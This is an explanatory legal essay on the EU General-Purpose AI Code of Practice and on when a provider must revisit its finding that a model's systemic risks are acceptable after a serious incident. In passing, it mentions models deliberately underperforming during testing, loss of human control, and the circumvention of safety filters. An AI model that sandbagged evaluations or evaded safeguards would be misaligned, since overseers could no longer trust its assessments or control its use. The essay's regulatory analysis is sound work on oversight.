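# Revisiting the decision that an AI model's systemic risk is acceptable after a serious incident, under the EU Code of Practice

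## What does a provider decide before releasing a model, and on what grounds?

Before releasing one of the most capable AI models, a company that has signed the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must determine that the model's systemic risks are acceptable and justify that finding to the European AI Office. If the model is later involved in a serious incident, must the company make that decision again, and what evidence would show that the earlier finding no longer holds?

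The legal basis for the decision is the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Part of the Act governs general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. The company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is its provider. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these providers. The Act lists only a few duties for them. The Code sets out the detailed procedure for deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable.

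### The duties in Article 55

Every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale across the value chain (the companies that build on a model and bring it to users). The impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

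Article 55(1), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces together with these definitions, obliges providers of such models to:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including the sources of those risks, whether they stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use;
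- keep track of, document and report to the AI Office, without undue delay, relevant information about serious incidents (events that the Act defines by their harm, such as a death) and possible corrective measures;
- ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The word "acceptable" does not appear in that list. A provider must assess and mitigate risks, but Article 55(1) sets no level to which it must reduce them before release. The Code makes this duty more specific by making release depend on a formal finding that the risks are acceptable. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that a regulation amending the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which compares the old and new wording, shows no change to Article 55.

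A model falls under these duties if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps). *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a provider can contest this presumption by showing, from the model's capabilities, that the model poses no systemic risk. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that the threshold covered every frontier model when the Code appeared in July 2025, but notes that the threshold might change.

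The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models released before 2 August 2025. Providers of some older models may therefore not yet have made a formal finding of acceptable risk to revisit after an incident.

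### The Code and who has signed it

Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025), and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, concern all providers of general-purpose models. The third, the Safety and Security Chapter, concerns only the small group whose models pose systemic risk.

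Signing is voluntary, and a signatory may withdraw at any time. Signing makes it easier to prove compliance. Under Article 55(2), providers may rely on a code of practice to do so until there is a European harmonised standard (a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request). The Act gives a presumption of conformity to providers that follow a harmonised standard, to the extent that it covers the duty in question, but not to providers that follow the Code. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues accordingly recognise in the objectives of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. In principle, the AI Office could therefore find that a company breached Article 55 even though it had followed the Code in full. Such a finding would be awkward, because the Commission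 and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have both confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance.

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and a number of smaller European and North American firms. xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter and must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. The list does not otherwise show who signed which chapters. For many of the smaller firms, this probably matters little in practice, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* makes the safety chapter optional for providers that neither develop nor intend to develop a model with systemic risk. Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed,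 initial signatories released*, and is not on the Commission's list.

A provider that does not sign the Code has the same duties under Article 55, but it must demonstrate compliance through other adequate means and report its measures to the AI Office. The European Commission expects it to explain how those measures satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's measures one by one. It may also face more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office starts out knowing less about what the provider does. For signatories, the Commission focuses its enforcement on monitoring whether they adhere to the Code. Bertuzzi reported that signatories were also expected to face smaller fines.

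The Code's wording matters even for companies that never signed it. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission also draws on the Code when it judges the alternative approaches that non-signatories adopt. A non-signatory makes no "acceptance determination" in the technical sense, but it would have trouble explaining to the AI Office why it had made no comparable decision.

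Several of the Code's central terms are open to interpretation, most obviously "acceptable". One recital requires signatories to interpret all commitments in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and stresses purposive interpretation because AI develops so quickly. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) illustrates this approach by analysing the Code's rules on who within a company is responsible for risk. It uses the usual methods of EU law: the ordinary meaning of the words, their place in the surrounding text and related law, and their purpose. It also considers proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a provision should have practical effect. These methods suit the rules on accepting risk equally well.

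### The full assessment, step by step

The safety chapter relies mainly on two documents. The Safety and Security Framework is the provider's standing account of how it assesses and mitigates systemic risk across its models. The Safety and Security Model Report covers one model and justifies the decision that its risks are acceptable. To get from the Framework's general method to the Model Report's specific conclusion, the provider carries out what the Code calls the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process, or full assessment for short.

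Measure 1.2 divides the full assessment into four steps. The provider identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses each of them, and determines whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds mitigations and assesses the risks again from the beginning. It must complete this process at least before placing the model on the market, and must repeat it when certain conditions for updating the Model Report are met. Between full assessments, the provider runs simpler evaluations at trigger points it chooses, and it monitors the model after release.

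Identification begins with a list. The provider considers five broad types of risk (to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole) and works out which specific risks could stem from its model and be systemic. It draws on general information, on what it knows about this model and similar ones, and on past serious incidents and near misses, which are situations in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. The outcome is not entirely in the provider's hands, because it must always include four risks that the drafters specified in advance:

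- enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, in which humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning help with large-scale sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

For every identified risk the provider then writes scenarios describing how the harm might come about.

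In the analysis step, the provider gathers evidence about the risk. It collects information that does not depend on the particular model, such as research literature, incident databases and interviews with experts, and it tests the model itself. It also traces how the risk could lead to harm and estimates the probability and severity of that harm. For cyber offence, a provider might study how criminals already use AI, test the model on increasingly difficult hacking tasks, and then estimate how much easier the model would make a real attack. This step also includes monitoring after release, so the analysis continues once the model is in use.

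The Code's appendices, as reproduced in the unofficial web edition *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), say that testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as skilfully as the people who might misuse it, and must guard against the model deliberately performing badly during testing. At least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most risks and methods. Independent external evaluators must also take part, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already passed through the process, or the provider looked for qualified evaluators early enough and found none. A provider that goes without them because it found none must count the missing evidence as an additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

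An appendix that is particularly relevant after an incident requires the provider to test its safety mitigations in a breadth and depth that match how much the acceptance determination depends on them. The provider must consider whether the mitigations work as planned, whether anyone is circumventing them or has done so, and how likely they are to become less effective. If a provider accepts a model because it is incapable of serious harm, it mainly needs evidence about the model's capabilities. If it accepts a capable model because filters will block dangerous requests, it needs equally good evidence about the filters, including how well they withstand attempts to defeat them.

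Measure 3.4 allows a provider to express its risk estimate as a qualitative score such as "moderate", a matrix of probability and impact (such as "unlikely" and "high"), or a quantitative estimate. This freedom is understandable because little is known about how often some of these harms occur, but it makes the estimate harder to test afterwards. Incidents can show, at least over time, that a predicted frequency was too low, but almost any single incident could be consistent with a rating of "moderate".

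In the third step, the provider determines whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the provider must implement safety mitigations, such as output filters, training the model to refuse certain requests or restricting access to vetted users, or security mitigations, which protect the model against theft and unauthorised access. The provider then returns to risk identification. It makes some sense to require a full reassessment before the provider concludes that the problem has gone, because a mitigation can create new weaknesses or merely shift misuse elsewhere.

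### What makes a risk acceptable

The Code's glossary does not define "acceptable". Under Measure 4.1, the provider must write its own criteria, explain how it will use them, and justify why using them ensures that each identified risk and the overall risk are acceptable. A model might pass on every individual risk, including cyber offence and biological weapons, and still have an unacceptable overall risk.

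Providers normally use systemic risk tiers as their criteria. The Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) requires the provider to define these tiers by what the model can do, and allows it to add other metrics, such as the model's behavioural tendencies or estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the level the model has reached, so that the scale still applies as models become more dangerous. The provider may use another kind of criterion only where tiers do not suit the risk, and never for the four specified risks, which include cyber offence.

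A model's tier does not by itself determine whether it is fit for release, because the Framework must also describe, at a high level, the mitigations needed once a model reaches each tier. The evaluation organisation METR (2025) wrote a template for companies, drawing primarily on the Code's safety chapter, whose sample wording defines an unacceptable tier as a level at which the risk would be unacceptable without adequate safety and security measures. Its example for cyber offence starts from a model's ability to carry out attacks autonomously. Under this wording, a model that has reached such a tier could still go on the market if its safeguards were good enough. The Code does not prescribe this wording, and companies may draw their lines differently.

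A provider can call a risk acceptable because the model lacks the dangerous ability or because safeguards will keep people from using it. A provider may rely on both grounds at once, which is a sensible precaution but can make it hard to tell afterwards which one the decision depended on.

Each provider decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees a safeguard in the requirement to define criteria and thresholds beforehand, because providers then cannot adjust their tolerance flexibly as a release decision approaches. The Code's timetable supports this reading. A provider must have its Framework approved internally no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, and no later than two weeks before placing the model on the market. But providers are also expected to update their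 Frameworks under Measure 1.3, which does not forbid loosening a threshold. A provider that did so would have to record how and why it made the change and give the AI Office access to the new version within five business days.

When the provider applies its criteria, it must include a safety margin that is appropriate for the risk and takes into account three kinds of limitations, changes and uncertainties.

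The sources of the risk may change after the assessment. A model can become more capable when its provider trains it further, connects it to new tools or lets it use more computation on each answer, so a test result from the month before release may no longer describe it accurately.

The assessment may be wrong. Testers may fail to bring out everything the model can do (under-elicitation). The drafters also point to how accurate similar assessments have been. If a company's evaluations have repeatedly underestimated its models, its next safety margin ought to be wider.

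The mitigations may fail because people circumvent, deactivate or subvert them. The drafters evidently did not expect mitigations to be perfect, and a margin gives the provider a reason to plan for some failures. The provider can also argue later that the margin already allowed for a particular failure. Whether that argument succeeds must depend on how clearly the provider described the margin beforehand.

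The Code does not set a minimum size for the margin or a method for calculating it. A provider that works with numbers can state the margin as the difference between its estimate and its limit. A provider that works with qualitative scores might require a model to stay well below a tier, or treat a borderline result as if the model had reached that tier.

Under the opening sentence of Measure 4.2, a signatory will proceed only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. The rest of the measure covers what it must do otherwise. "Proceed" includes continuing to develop the model, making it available on the market and using it, so the determination is a condition for keeping a model available and using it inside the company, as well as for launching it. On a literal reading, a provider that no longer considers the risks acceptable cannot rely on its launch decision as permission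 to continue.

### What the Model Report must record

The provider has to put its reasons in writing. Measure 7.2, under the heading "Reasons for proceeding", requires the Model Report to contain:

- the provider's detailed justification for finding the model's systemic risks acceptable, with particulars of the safety margins it applied;
- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
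- a description of how the provider decided to proceed, including whether outside actors such as governments informed the decision, and whether and how independent external evaluators did.

A signatory must give the AI Office access to the Model Report, which includes its reasons for releasing the model, by the time it places the model on the market. If the Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the full report may arrive up to 15 business days late, but the signatory must then provide an interim report without delay, containing everything in Measure 7.2. The provider makes the release decision itself, as no measure in the chapter requires the Office's approval before release.

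The people who want to release the model should not make the decision alone. Under Measure 8.1, the provider assigns responsibility for managing the risks, overseeing how the company manages them, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving the board assurance that it is adequate. The Code presumes that a provider has fulfilled the measure if, among other things, it gives the supporting and monitoring role to a senior executive who does not also run research or product development. The AI Office would naturally check the provider's account of how it decided to proceed for signs that this executive had any influence.

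Critics doubt that these records reveal enough. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the Office has little power over the definitions it enforces against, and that providers make consequential choices about what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing, without having to disclose them as choices. GovAI makes a narrower complaint, that biological risk evaluations are hard to compare across providers because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Martino Lena's point is somewhat too strong for signatories, who must describe how they decided to proceed, keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and be able to justify certain choices of method if the Office asks. But a company can satisfy these provisions with a fairly general account. If it writes that testing stopped once results were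 "sufficient", the Office learns little about why it stopped there.

After an incident, the most important entry in the Model Report is the list of conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. In this list, the provider states in advance what would reopen its decision. Measure 7.6, which governs updates to the Model Report, gives a listed condition occurring as its first example of a reason to update. If a provider has written "our finding depends on no one doing X" and someone then does X, the provider will find it hard to maintain that the finding is unaffected. The provider writes the list before release, when it does not yet know what will go wrong or what withdrawing a popular product would cost.

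The wording of a condition affects how easily people can tell whether it has occurred. People can observe and agree on a condition such as "if an outside tester gets past the filter in more than a stated share of attempts". With "if our safeguards prove inadequate", the company would first have to settle the disputed question of whether they were adequate. The Code requires the conditions to be reasonably foreseeable but does not otherwise prescribe how precise they must be. A provider has an incentive to keep the list short, or to fill it with extreme catastrophes that anyone would recognise without it.

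That temptation has some limits. "Reasonably foreseeable" is most naturally read as an objective standard, so the AI Office could object to a list that left out an obvious way for the justification to fail. The purposive reading that the Code requires supports the same conclusion. Leaving an event off the list also does not fully protect the provider, because the grounds for an update in Measure 7.6 are examples, and they include events that the provider never listed. A provider with a short list therefore loses a clear signal that something has gone wrong, but still has a duty to notice it.

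The public may never see the list of conditions. Measure 10.2 requires providers to publish a summarised version of the Model Report where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and mitigations, but the measure does not mention the conditions. Outsiders may therefore have to rely on the provider or the AI Office to learn whether an incident has triggered one of them.

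### A hypothetical model

The example below applies these rules to a hypothetical company and model. Its figures are also invented, and they are more exact than the Code requires.

A signatory plans to release a general-purpose model with systemic risk. Cyber offence is one of the four specified risks, so the company must assess it and define tiers for it. In the company's tests, the model falls below the top tier. It is still capable enough to be of some use to attackers, and the company protects it with safeguards, including a filter on dangerous requests and answers.

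The company also sets a numerical limit, which Measure 4.1 permits by allowing tiers to incorporate risk estimates. It will accept no more than 0.15 events of serious cyber misuse a year, or one in a little under seven years on average. With the safeguards in place, it expects 0.1 events a year, or one in ten years. The difference of 0.05 is the safety margin, which has to cover later gains in capability, errors in testing and failures of the safeguards. The model would exceed the limit if the true rate were more than one and a half times the company's estimate.

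On this basis the company determines that the risk from cyber offence is acceptable. It reaches the same conclusion for the other identified risks and the overall risk, and releases the model. In its Model Report, the company justifies these conclusions by claiming that the model's capabilities are below the top tier and that the safeguards will limit serious misuse to about 0.1 events a year.

The Model Report lists one condition under which the justification would no longer hold, which is that someone bypasses the filter and uses the bypass in a real attack. This condition is specific enough for investigators to establish whether it has been met, and it applies regardless of how much damage the attack causes. But it is narrow and would not cover a bypass that a researcher demonstrates and reports without attacking anyone, an attack in which the model helped through requests the filter was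 never meant to stop, or new tests that place the model in the top tier after all.

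## Does a serious incident by itself oblige the provider to repeat the assessment?

A serious incident by itself probably does not oblige the provider to repeat the assessment in every case. Article 55(1) of the AI Act contains no rule on repeating an assessment after an incident, so the answer depends on the Code. The Code requires a full assessment when the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risks. The accompanying list of examples includes serious incidents without qualification, so a provider that does not want to repeat its assessment needs a reason why its own incident does not meet this condition.

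### From an incident to a full assessment

Measure 1.2 requires the provider to assess risk continuously. As well as running light evaluations and monitoring the model after release, the provider must take into account relevant information about serious incidents. Depending on the results, it broadens or deepens its assessment, or carries out a full one. It must also adjust its mitigations to what it learns, including by addressing serious incidents "as appropriate".

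This continuous duty leaves the provider a choice. Suppose criminals use a model to break into a hospital's network. The provider could deepen its assessment by setting the model harder hacking tasks, or broaden it by testing the model against kinds of equipment left out of earlier tests. Neither step would require the provider to decide again whether the model's risks are acceptable.

Measure 1.2 removes that choice in some situations. After release, the provider must carry out another full assessment whenever the first or third paragraph of Measure 7.6 applies. The third paragraph sets a six-monthly timetable for the most capable models. An incident can trigger the first paragraph, which requires the provider to update its Model Report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its justification no longer stands as written. Samwald and colleagues give five examples of such grounds:

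- one of the conditions that the provider listed in the Model Report has occurred;
- the model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies or affordances (such as its access to tools) have changed or will change materially;
- the model's use, or its integration into AI systems, has changed or will change materially;
- serious incidents or near misses involving the model or a similar model have occurred;
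- other developments, such as a major advance in evaluation methods, suggest that the assessment is materially inaccurate.

A full assessment goes together with an updated Model Report, which the provider must base on the assessment's results. The provider has to determine again whether the risks are acceptable, justify its answer, and explain in a changelog how and why the report has changed. It must normally give the AI Office access to the new version within five business days of approving it. A provider that only widens its testing has none of these duties, so the choice between the two responses affects how much the AI Office learns as well as how much work the provider does.

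A provider that starts with wider testing may still have to do a full assessment. If the harder hacking tasks show that the model is more capable than described in the Model Report, those results are themselves reasonable grounds for an update.

### Three ways to read the list of examples

The disagreement is about how the fourth example relates to the general test before it. On an automatic reading, any serious incident involving the model is a reasonable ground, because the drafters listed incidents as an example without adding any further condition. The provider would then have to repeat the full assessment, whatever it thinks of the incident.

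A case-by-case reading gives the general test priority over the examples. The examples show where a provider should look for problems, but a full assessment becomes mandatory only if the incident undermines the justification.

The third possibility is a rebuttable presumption, under which a serious incident counts as a reasonable ground unless the provider shows, with recorded reasons, that the justification still stands.

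If someone bypasses the filter on the hypothetical model from the previous section and uses the bypass in a real attack, all three readings lead to a full assessment, because the provider has stated that its justification would then no longer hold.

Suppose attackers cause serious damage with the model's help, using harmless-looking requests that the filter was never meant to stop. The listed condition has not occurred. On the automatic reading, the provider must still carry out a full assessment. On the case-by-case reading, the provider first considers whether the attack casts doubt on its claims about the model's capabilities and safeguards, and it may argue that it always expected such an event about once every ten years. Under the presumption, the provider can make the same argument, but it must reassess if the argument fails or if it cannot find out what happened.

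An incident with an unknown cause is the hardest case. Under a case-by-case reading of the Code, a provider may conclude that it knows too little to have grounds to reassess, whereas under the presumption that lack of knowledge leads to a full assessment.

### Testing the readings against the rest of the Code

The literal wording supports the automatic reading. The drafters required changes in a model's capabilities or use to be material, but did not require this of incidents. They also gave the occurrence of an incident as an example of a reasonable ground, not just as a factor in deciding whether one exists.

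However, this reading has implausible results if applied consistently. The same example covers both near misses and similar models. The glossary defines similar models as general-purpose models that the provider assumes to have materially similar capabilities, tendencies and affordances. Suppose eight companies offered similar models and each disclosed one near miss a month. Each company would face 96 triggering events a year, most of them involving other companies' products. A provider could deal with several events in one assessment, since it has a "reasonable amount of time" to complete an update, but it would almost always have an assessment in progress.

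The automatic reading also fits poorly with Measure 1.2, which expressly includes information about serious incidents among the things that may lead a provider either to widen its assessment or to carry out a full one. If every serious incident required a full assessment, providers would have little choice between the two after an incident. They would still have that choice for early warning signs, which they must also track, so the argument is not conclusive. Measure 3.5 supports it, though, because one purpose of monitoring a model after release is to inform *whether* an update to the Model Report is necessary, and the suggested monitoring methods include forms for reporting serious incidents. The drafters evidently expected providers to use some judgement about the reports they receive.

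The case-by-case reading avoids these problems, but its strict form sets too high a threshold. Measure 7.6 requires reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been undermined, not proof. Under the Code, a provider carries out a full assessment to find out whether the risks are still acceptable, so it should not have to establish that its justification has failed before starting one. The strict form also makes the fourth example almost pointless, because an incident that demonstrably undermined the justification would meet the general test even if it were not listed as an example.

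#### The comparison with Measure 1.3

Measure 1.3 governs updates to the company-wide Framework. At least every 12 months, the provider must assess whether the Framework is adequate and whether the provider is adhering to it. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the Framework's adequacy or the provider's adherence. The test for an earlier assessment is almost the same as in Measure 7.6, and its examples also include serious incidents and near misses. Under Measure 1.3, however, these count only if they are "likely to indicate" that the risks from at least one of the provider's models are not acceptable.

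It is more convincing to confine the qualification to the Framework than to treat it as evidence of what the drafters meant in Measure 7.6 as well, because they limited the example to incidents that probably show unacceptable risk in only one of the two measures. The difference also makes sense, since an incident involving one model is only indirect evidence about a company-wide document but bears directly on the report that justifies releasing that model. A provider that waits for such an incident is therefore applying the Framework's threshold to the Model Report, where the threshold is lower.

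#### Proportionality, precaution and purpose

The recitals partly support each side. Under recital (c), providers should assess and mitigate risks in proportion to those risks. This counts against a full assessment after every minor near miss at a competitor. But the recital is mainly about the degree of scrutiny, particularly how detailed documentation and reporting should be, so a provider can use it more convincingly to argue for a short reassessment than for none.

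Recital (g) stresses the precautionary principle, particularly for systemic risks where the available scientific data do not yet permit a complete assessment. After an incident, a provider often cannot assess the risk completely, at least for the first few weeks. The principle supports reassessing when the cause is unclear, which makes the strict case-by-case reading harder to defend.

The instruction in recital (i) to interpret the Code in light of its purpose supports a similar reading. A provider should not be able to avoid a reassessment by declining to investigate. But the Code's purpose does not favour requiring a reassessment after every serious incident either, because re-examining irrelevant incidents would take skilled evaluators' time away from dangerous ones.

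The full assessment may also be less burdensome because Measure 1.2 allows a provider to reuse parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate. After a cyberattack, the provider of the hypothetical model might rerun its hacking tests and revise its estimate of cyber misuse while keeping its recent results on biological weapons. This weakens the objection that the automatic reading would be unworkable. However, the provider still has to go through the steps, check which parts remain appropriate and reach a new conclusion on whether the risks are acceptable.

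#### Why a presumption fits best

The presumption gives effect to both halves of Measure 7.6. A serious incident can be a reasonable ground for doubt about a model until the provider finds facts that remove that doubt. For example, an investigation might establish that the model's output played no part in the harm, or that the harm was unrelated to any risk the provider had to assess.

The presumption can also vary in strength. If the provider's own model helped cause a death or a major cyberattack, the provider would need to explain thoroughly why it left its assessment unchanged. For a near miss involving a competitor's model, it might be enough to note briefly that the provider's own system has no equivalent of the competitor's faulty safeguard.

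A weakness of this reading is that the drafters wrote no presumption into Measure 7.6, although they wrote an express one into Measure 8.1. The presumption about incidents is therefore an interpretation that reconciles several provisions, and a provider could reasonably argue for the case-by-case test instead. In practice the two approaches lead to similar results if the provider takes "reasonable grounds" seriously and investigates promptly. Guidance from the AI Office could settle the matter, since recital (i) requires signatories to interpret the chapter in line with it.

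### How the wording changed during drafting

The drafters changed the trigger twice before settling on the final wording. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), by Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, the trigger led directly to a new risk assessment. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), by the same experts, it led to an update of the Model Report. Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives their publication dates as 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025.

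| | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| General test | The provider perceives a major change of circumstances, or has major reasons to doubt earlier results | The provider has reason to believe that a material change in the risk landscape materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk | The provider has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification |
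| Incidents given as examples | Serious incidents from this model or similar models | Serious incidents | Serious incidents and near misses involving this model or a similar model |
| Fixed timetable | At least every six months | None | At least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |

The final wording is broader than the third draft's because the drafters added near misses and similar models to the example and removed the requirement of a material change in the risk landscape. If a filter was always weaker than its provider believed, an attack that exposes the weakness may not change the risk landscape, but it can undermine a justification that relied on the filter.

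The drafting history of the Framework rule strengthens the comparison with Measure 1.3. The *Third Draft* listed a serious incident report as one way a provider might learn of changes that could significantly undermine its Framework, and did not require the incident to indicate unacceptable risk. In the final version, the drafters added that limitation for the Framework but widened the example for the Model Report. The difference looks deliberate, although the drafters reorganised much of the text in the same round and may not have compared the two lists.

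Other parts of the drafting history favour a more flexible approach. The list in the third draft included improvements in mitigations, which would not normally undermine a finding that risks are acceptable. At that stage, the drafters were evidently listing developments that might matter, without implying that each always would. They removed this example from the final list, which weakens the argument.

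The third draft also had something close to the presumption. An updated Model Report had to explain, where applicable, why the provider had concluded that there was no material change and that no further assessment was necessary. The provider had to give the AI Office every updated Model Report, so the Office would have received that explanation without asking for it. The final Code has no equivalent. A provider could argue that the drafters considered a duty to explain and rejected it. But the drafters may equally have dropped it to reduce paperwork, since every update in the final version rests on a full assessment, which leaves no obvious place for a report explaining why none was done.

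In notes published with the third draft, the chairs explained that they had replaced the fixed six-monthly cycle with more flexible triggers so that the Code would not create unnecessary work. Their summary of the new rule on updating Model Reports quoted the general test but not the examples, which fits the case-by-case reading slightly better than the automatic one. They also removed an earlier requirement for providers to define corrective measures in advance, citing feedback about the complexity of real-world incidents. The chairs did not address in these notes whether an incident is enough by itself to require a new assessment.

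None of this counts for much against the final wording. The chairs warned in the *Second Draft* that they might not yet have addressed passages left unchanged, and in the *Third Draft* that the text still lacked the clarity and coherence they expected of the final Code.

### The six-monthly update

For a provider's most capable models, an incident may change only the timing of the next full assessment. The third paragraph of Measure 7.6 already requires the provider to carry out a full assessment of these models and give the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months.

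Suppose the provider of the hypothetical model releases it on 1 January as its most capable model and gives it new tools in the spring. A full assessment is due by 1 July whether or not anyone misuses the model. If a serious attack happens in February, the three readings may lead to different results, because the provider might have to reassess months early. That update would presumably also restart the six-month period, although the Code does not address the point. If the attack happens in mid-June, the readings hardly differ in practice, because the provider can examine the attack in the update it is already preparing.

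There are three exceptions. A provider does not need to produce the six-monthly update if:

- the model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and affordances have not changed since the provider last gave the AI Office the Model Report or an update;
- the provider will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month;
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer than a suitable reference model for every identified systemic risk.

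These exceptions apply only to the timetable. A provider that qualifies for one must still carry out a full assessment if an incident gives it reasonable grounds to doubt its justification. For a model covered by an exception, whether a reassessment takes place at all can depend on how the fourth example is read. The same is true of models that are not among the provider's most capable, because the timetable never applied to them.

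An incident may reveal a dangerous ability that the model had from the start but that the provider's tests missed. Strictly speaking, the model has not changed, so under the exception for unchanged models the provider may not owe a six-monthly update. The test in the first paragraph still covers this case, because a justification can fail without any change in the model.

A provider that is about to release a successor cannot let the old model's assessment lapse on the assumption that the new assessment will cover it, particularly if the two models have different safeguards. The old model may remain available for months after the successor's release. The successor needs its own full assessment before release, which must take into account what the provider knows about incidents involving similar models.

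An incident can also remove the third exception. A reference model is a model that other models are compared against, and it must either have gone through a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared. It loses this status if there are reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are not acceptable. A provider that relied on it then has six months to find another reference model or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. An incident involving one model can therefore lead to assessments of other models.

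### What record a decision not to reassess leaves

If a provider investigates an incident involving its own model, concludes that its justification still stands and decides against a full assessment, it very probably must keep track of that decision as a key decision under Measure 10.1. This is because choosing how far to extend the assessment is part of the continuous duty in Measure 1.2.

The record may still contain little. Measure 10.1 expressly requires providers to keep track of justifications only for their choice of particular practices or methods. It does not specifically require reasons for leaving an assessment unchanged. The provider may also keep the information in different places and compile it only when the AI Office asks, by which time staff may find it hard to separate what they knew when they made the decision from what they learned later. If nobody at the company considered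 a reassessment, there is no decision to record.

A careful provider would write a dated note soon after the incident, explaining what happened, which parts of the justification it considered and why they still hold. It could also specify in its Framework which kinds of incident will lead to a full assessment. The AI Office, which has access to the Framework, could then check whether the provider followed its own rule.

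The safety chapter does not require the provider to send the AI Office a decision against reassessment unless the Office asks for it. But the Office may learn of the decision indirectly from the serious incident reports that the provider must submit separately. In its initial report, the provider must state what, if anything, it has done or intends to do in response. Its final report must include a root cause analysis that covers any failure or circumvention of mitigations. Until the incident is resolved, the provider must also send an update at least every four weeks. The glossary treats an incident as resolved only once the provider has adopted corrective measures to rectify the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. Every serious incident involving the provider's model therefore requires some assessment, though not necessarily a full one. If the Office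 reads that a filter failed and receives no updated Model Report, it has reason to ask for the provider's records.

This indirect route is largely missing for near misses and for incidents that involve only another company's model. Measure 7.6 includes both among its examples, but neither obliges the provider to file an incident report. The Office receives a provider's data on near misses only when they form part of a pattern connected to a serious incident that the provider has to report anyway. Otherwise, if the provider decides that such an event does not justify a reassessment, the Office may not learn of that decision until it asks.

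## Which incidents can reopen the decision?

Events that a provider does not have to report can still reopen the decision. The reporting duty covers serious incidents, which the AI Act defines by the harm they cause. A reassessment under Measure 7.6 can also follow a near miss, an incident involving another company's similar model, or another event that shows the original assessment was wrong. Several of the best-known incidents of 2026 happened during internal testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to such testing.

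### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49), which *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* quotes in full, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights; or
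- serious harm to property or the environment.

The same definition also applies to a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems in Article 73. The European Commission (2025) discusses the definition in draft guidance on that duty, but expressly does not cover the duty of general-purpose model providers under Article 55. Some difficulties in applying the definition to models therefore remain unresolved.

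The definition refers to an AI system, whereas Article 55 and the Code regulate models. Under the Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. This difference matters less in practice, because a model cannot do much harm without some software around it. An agent, meaning a model that can use tools and carry out long tasks on its own, is quite easy to regard as a system. The Code also links models to the definition through its test of whether the model's involvement led to the harm, directly or indirectly. If another company builds a medical chatbot on a provider's model and the chatbot contributes to a death, the model's provider may have a serious incident to report. But if the fault lies in the other company's software, the incident might not affect the reasons for accepting the model's risks.

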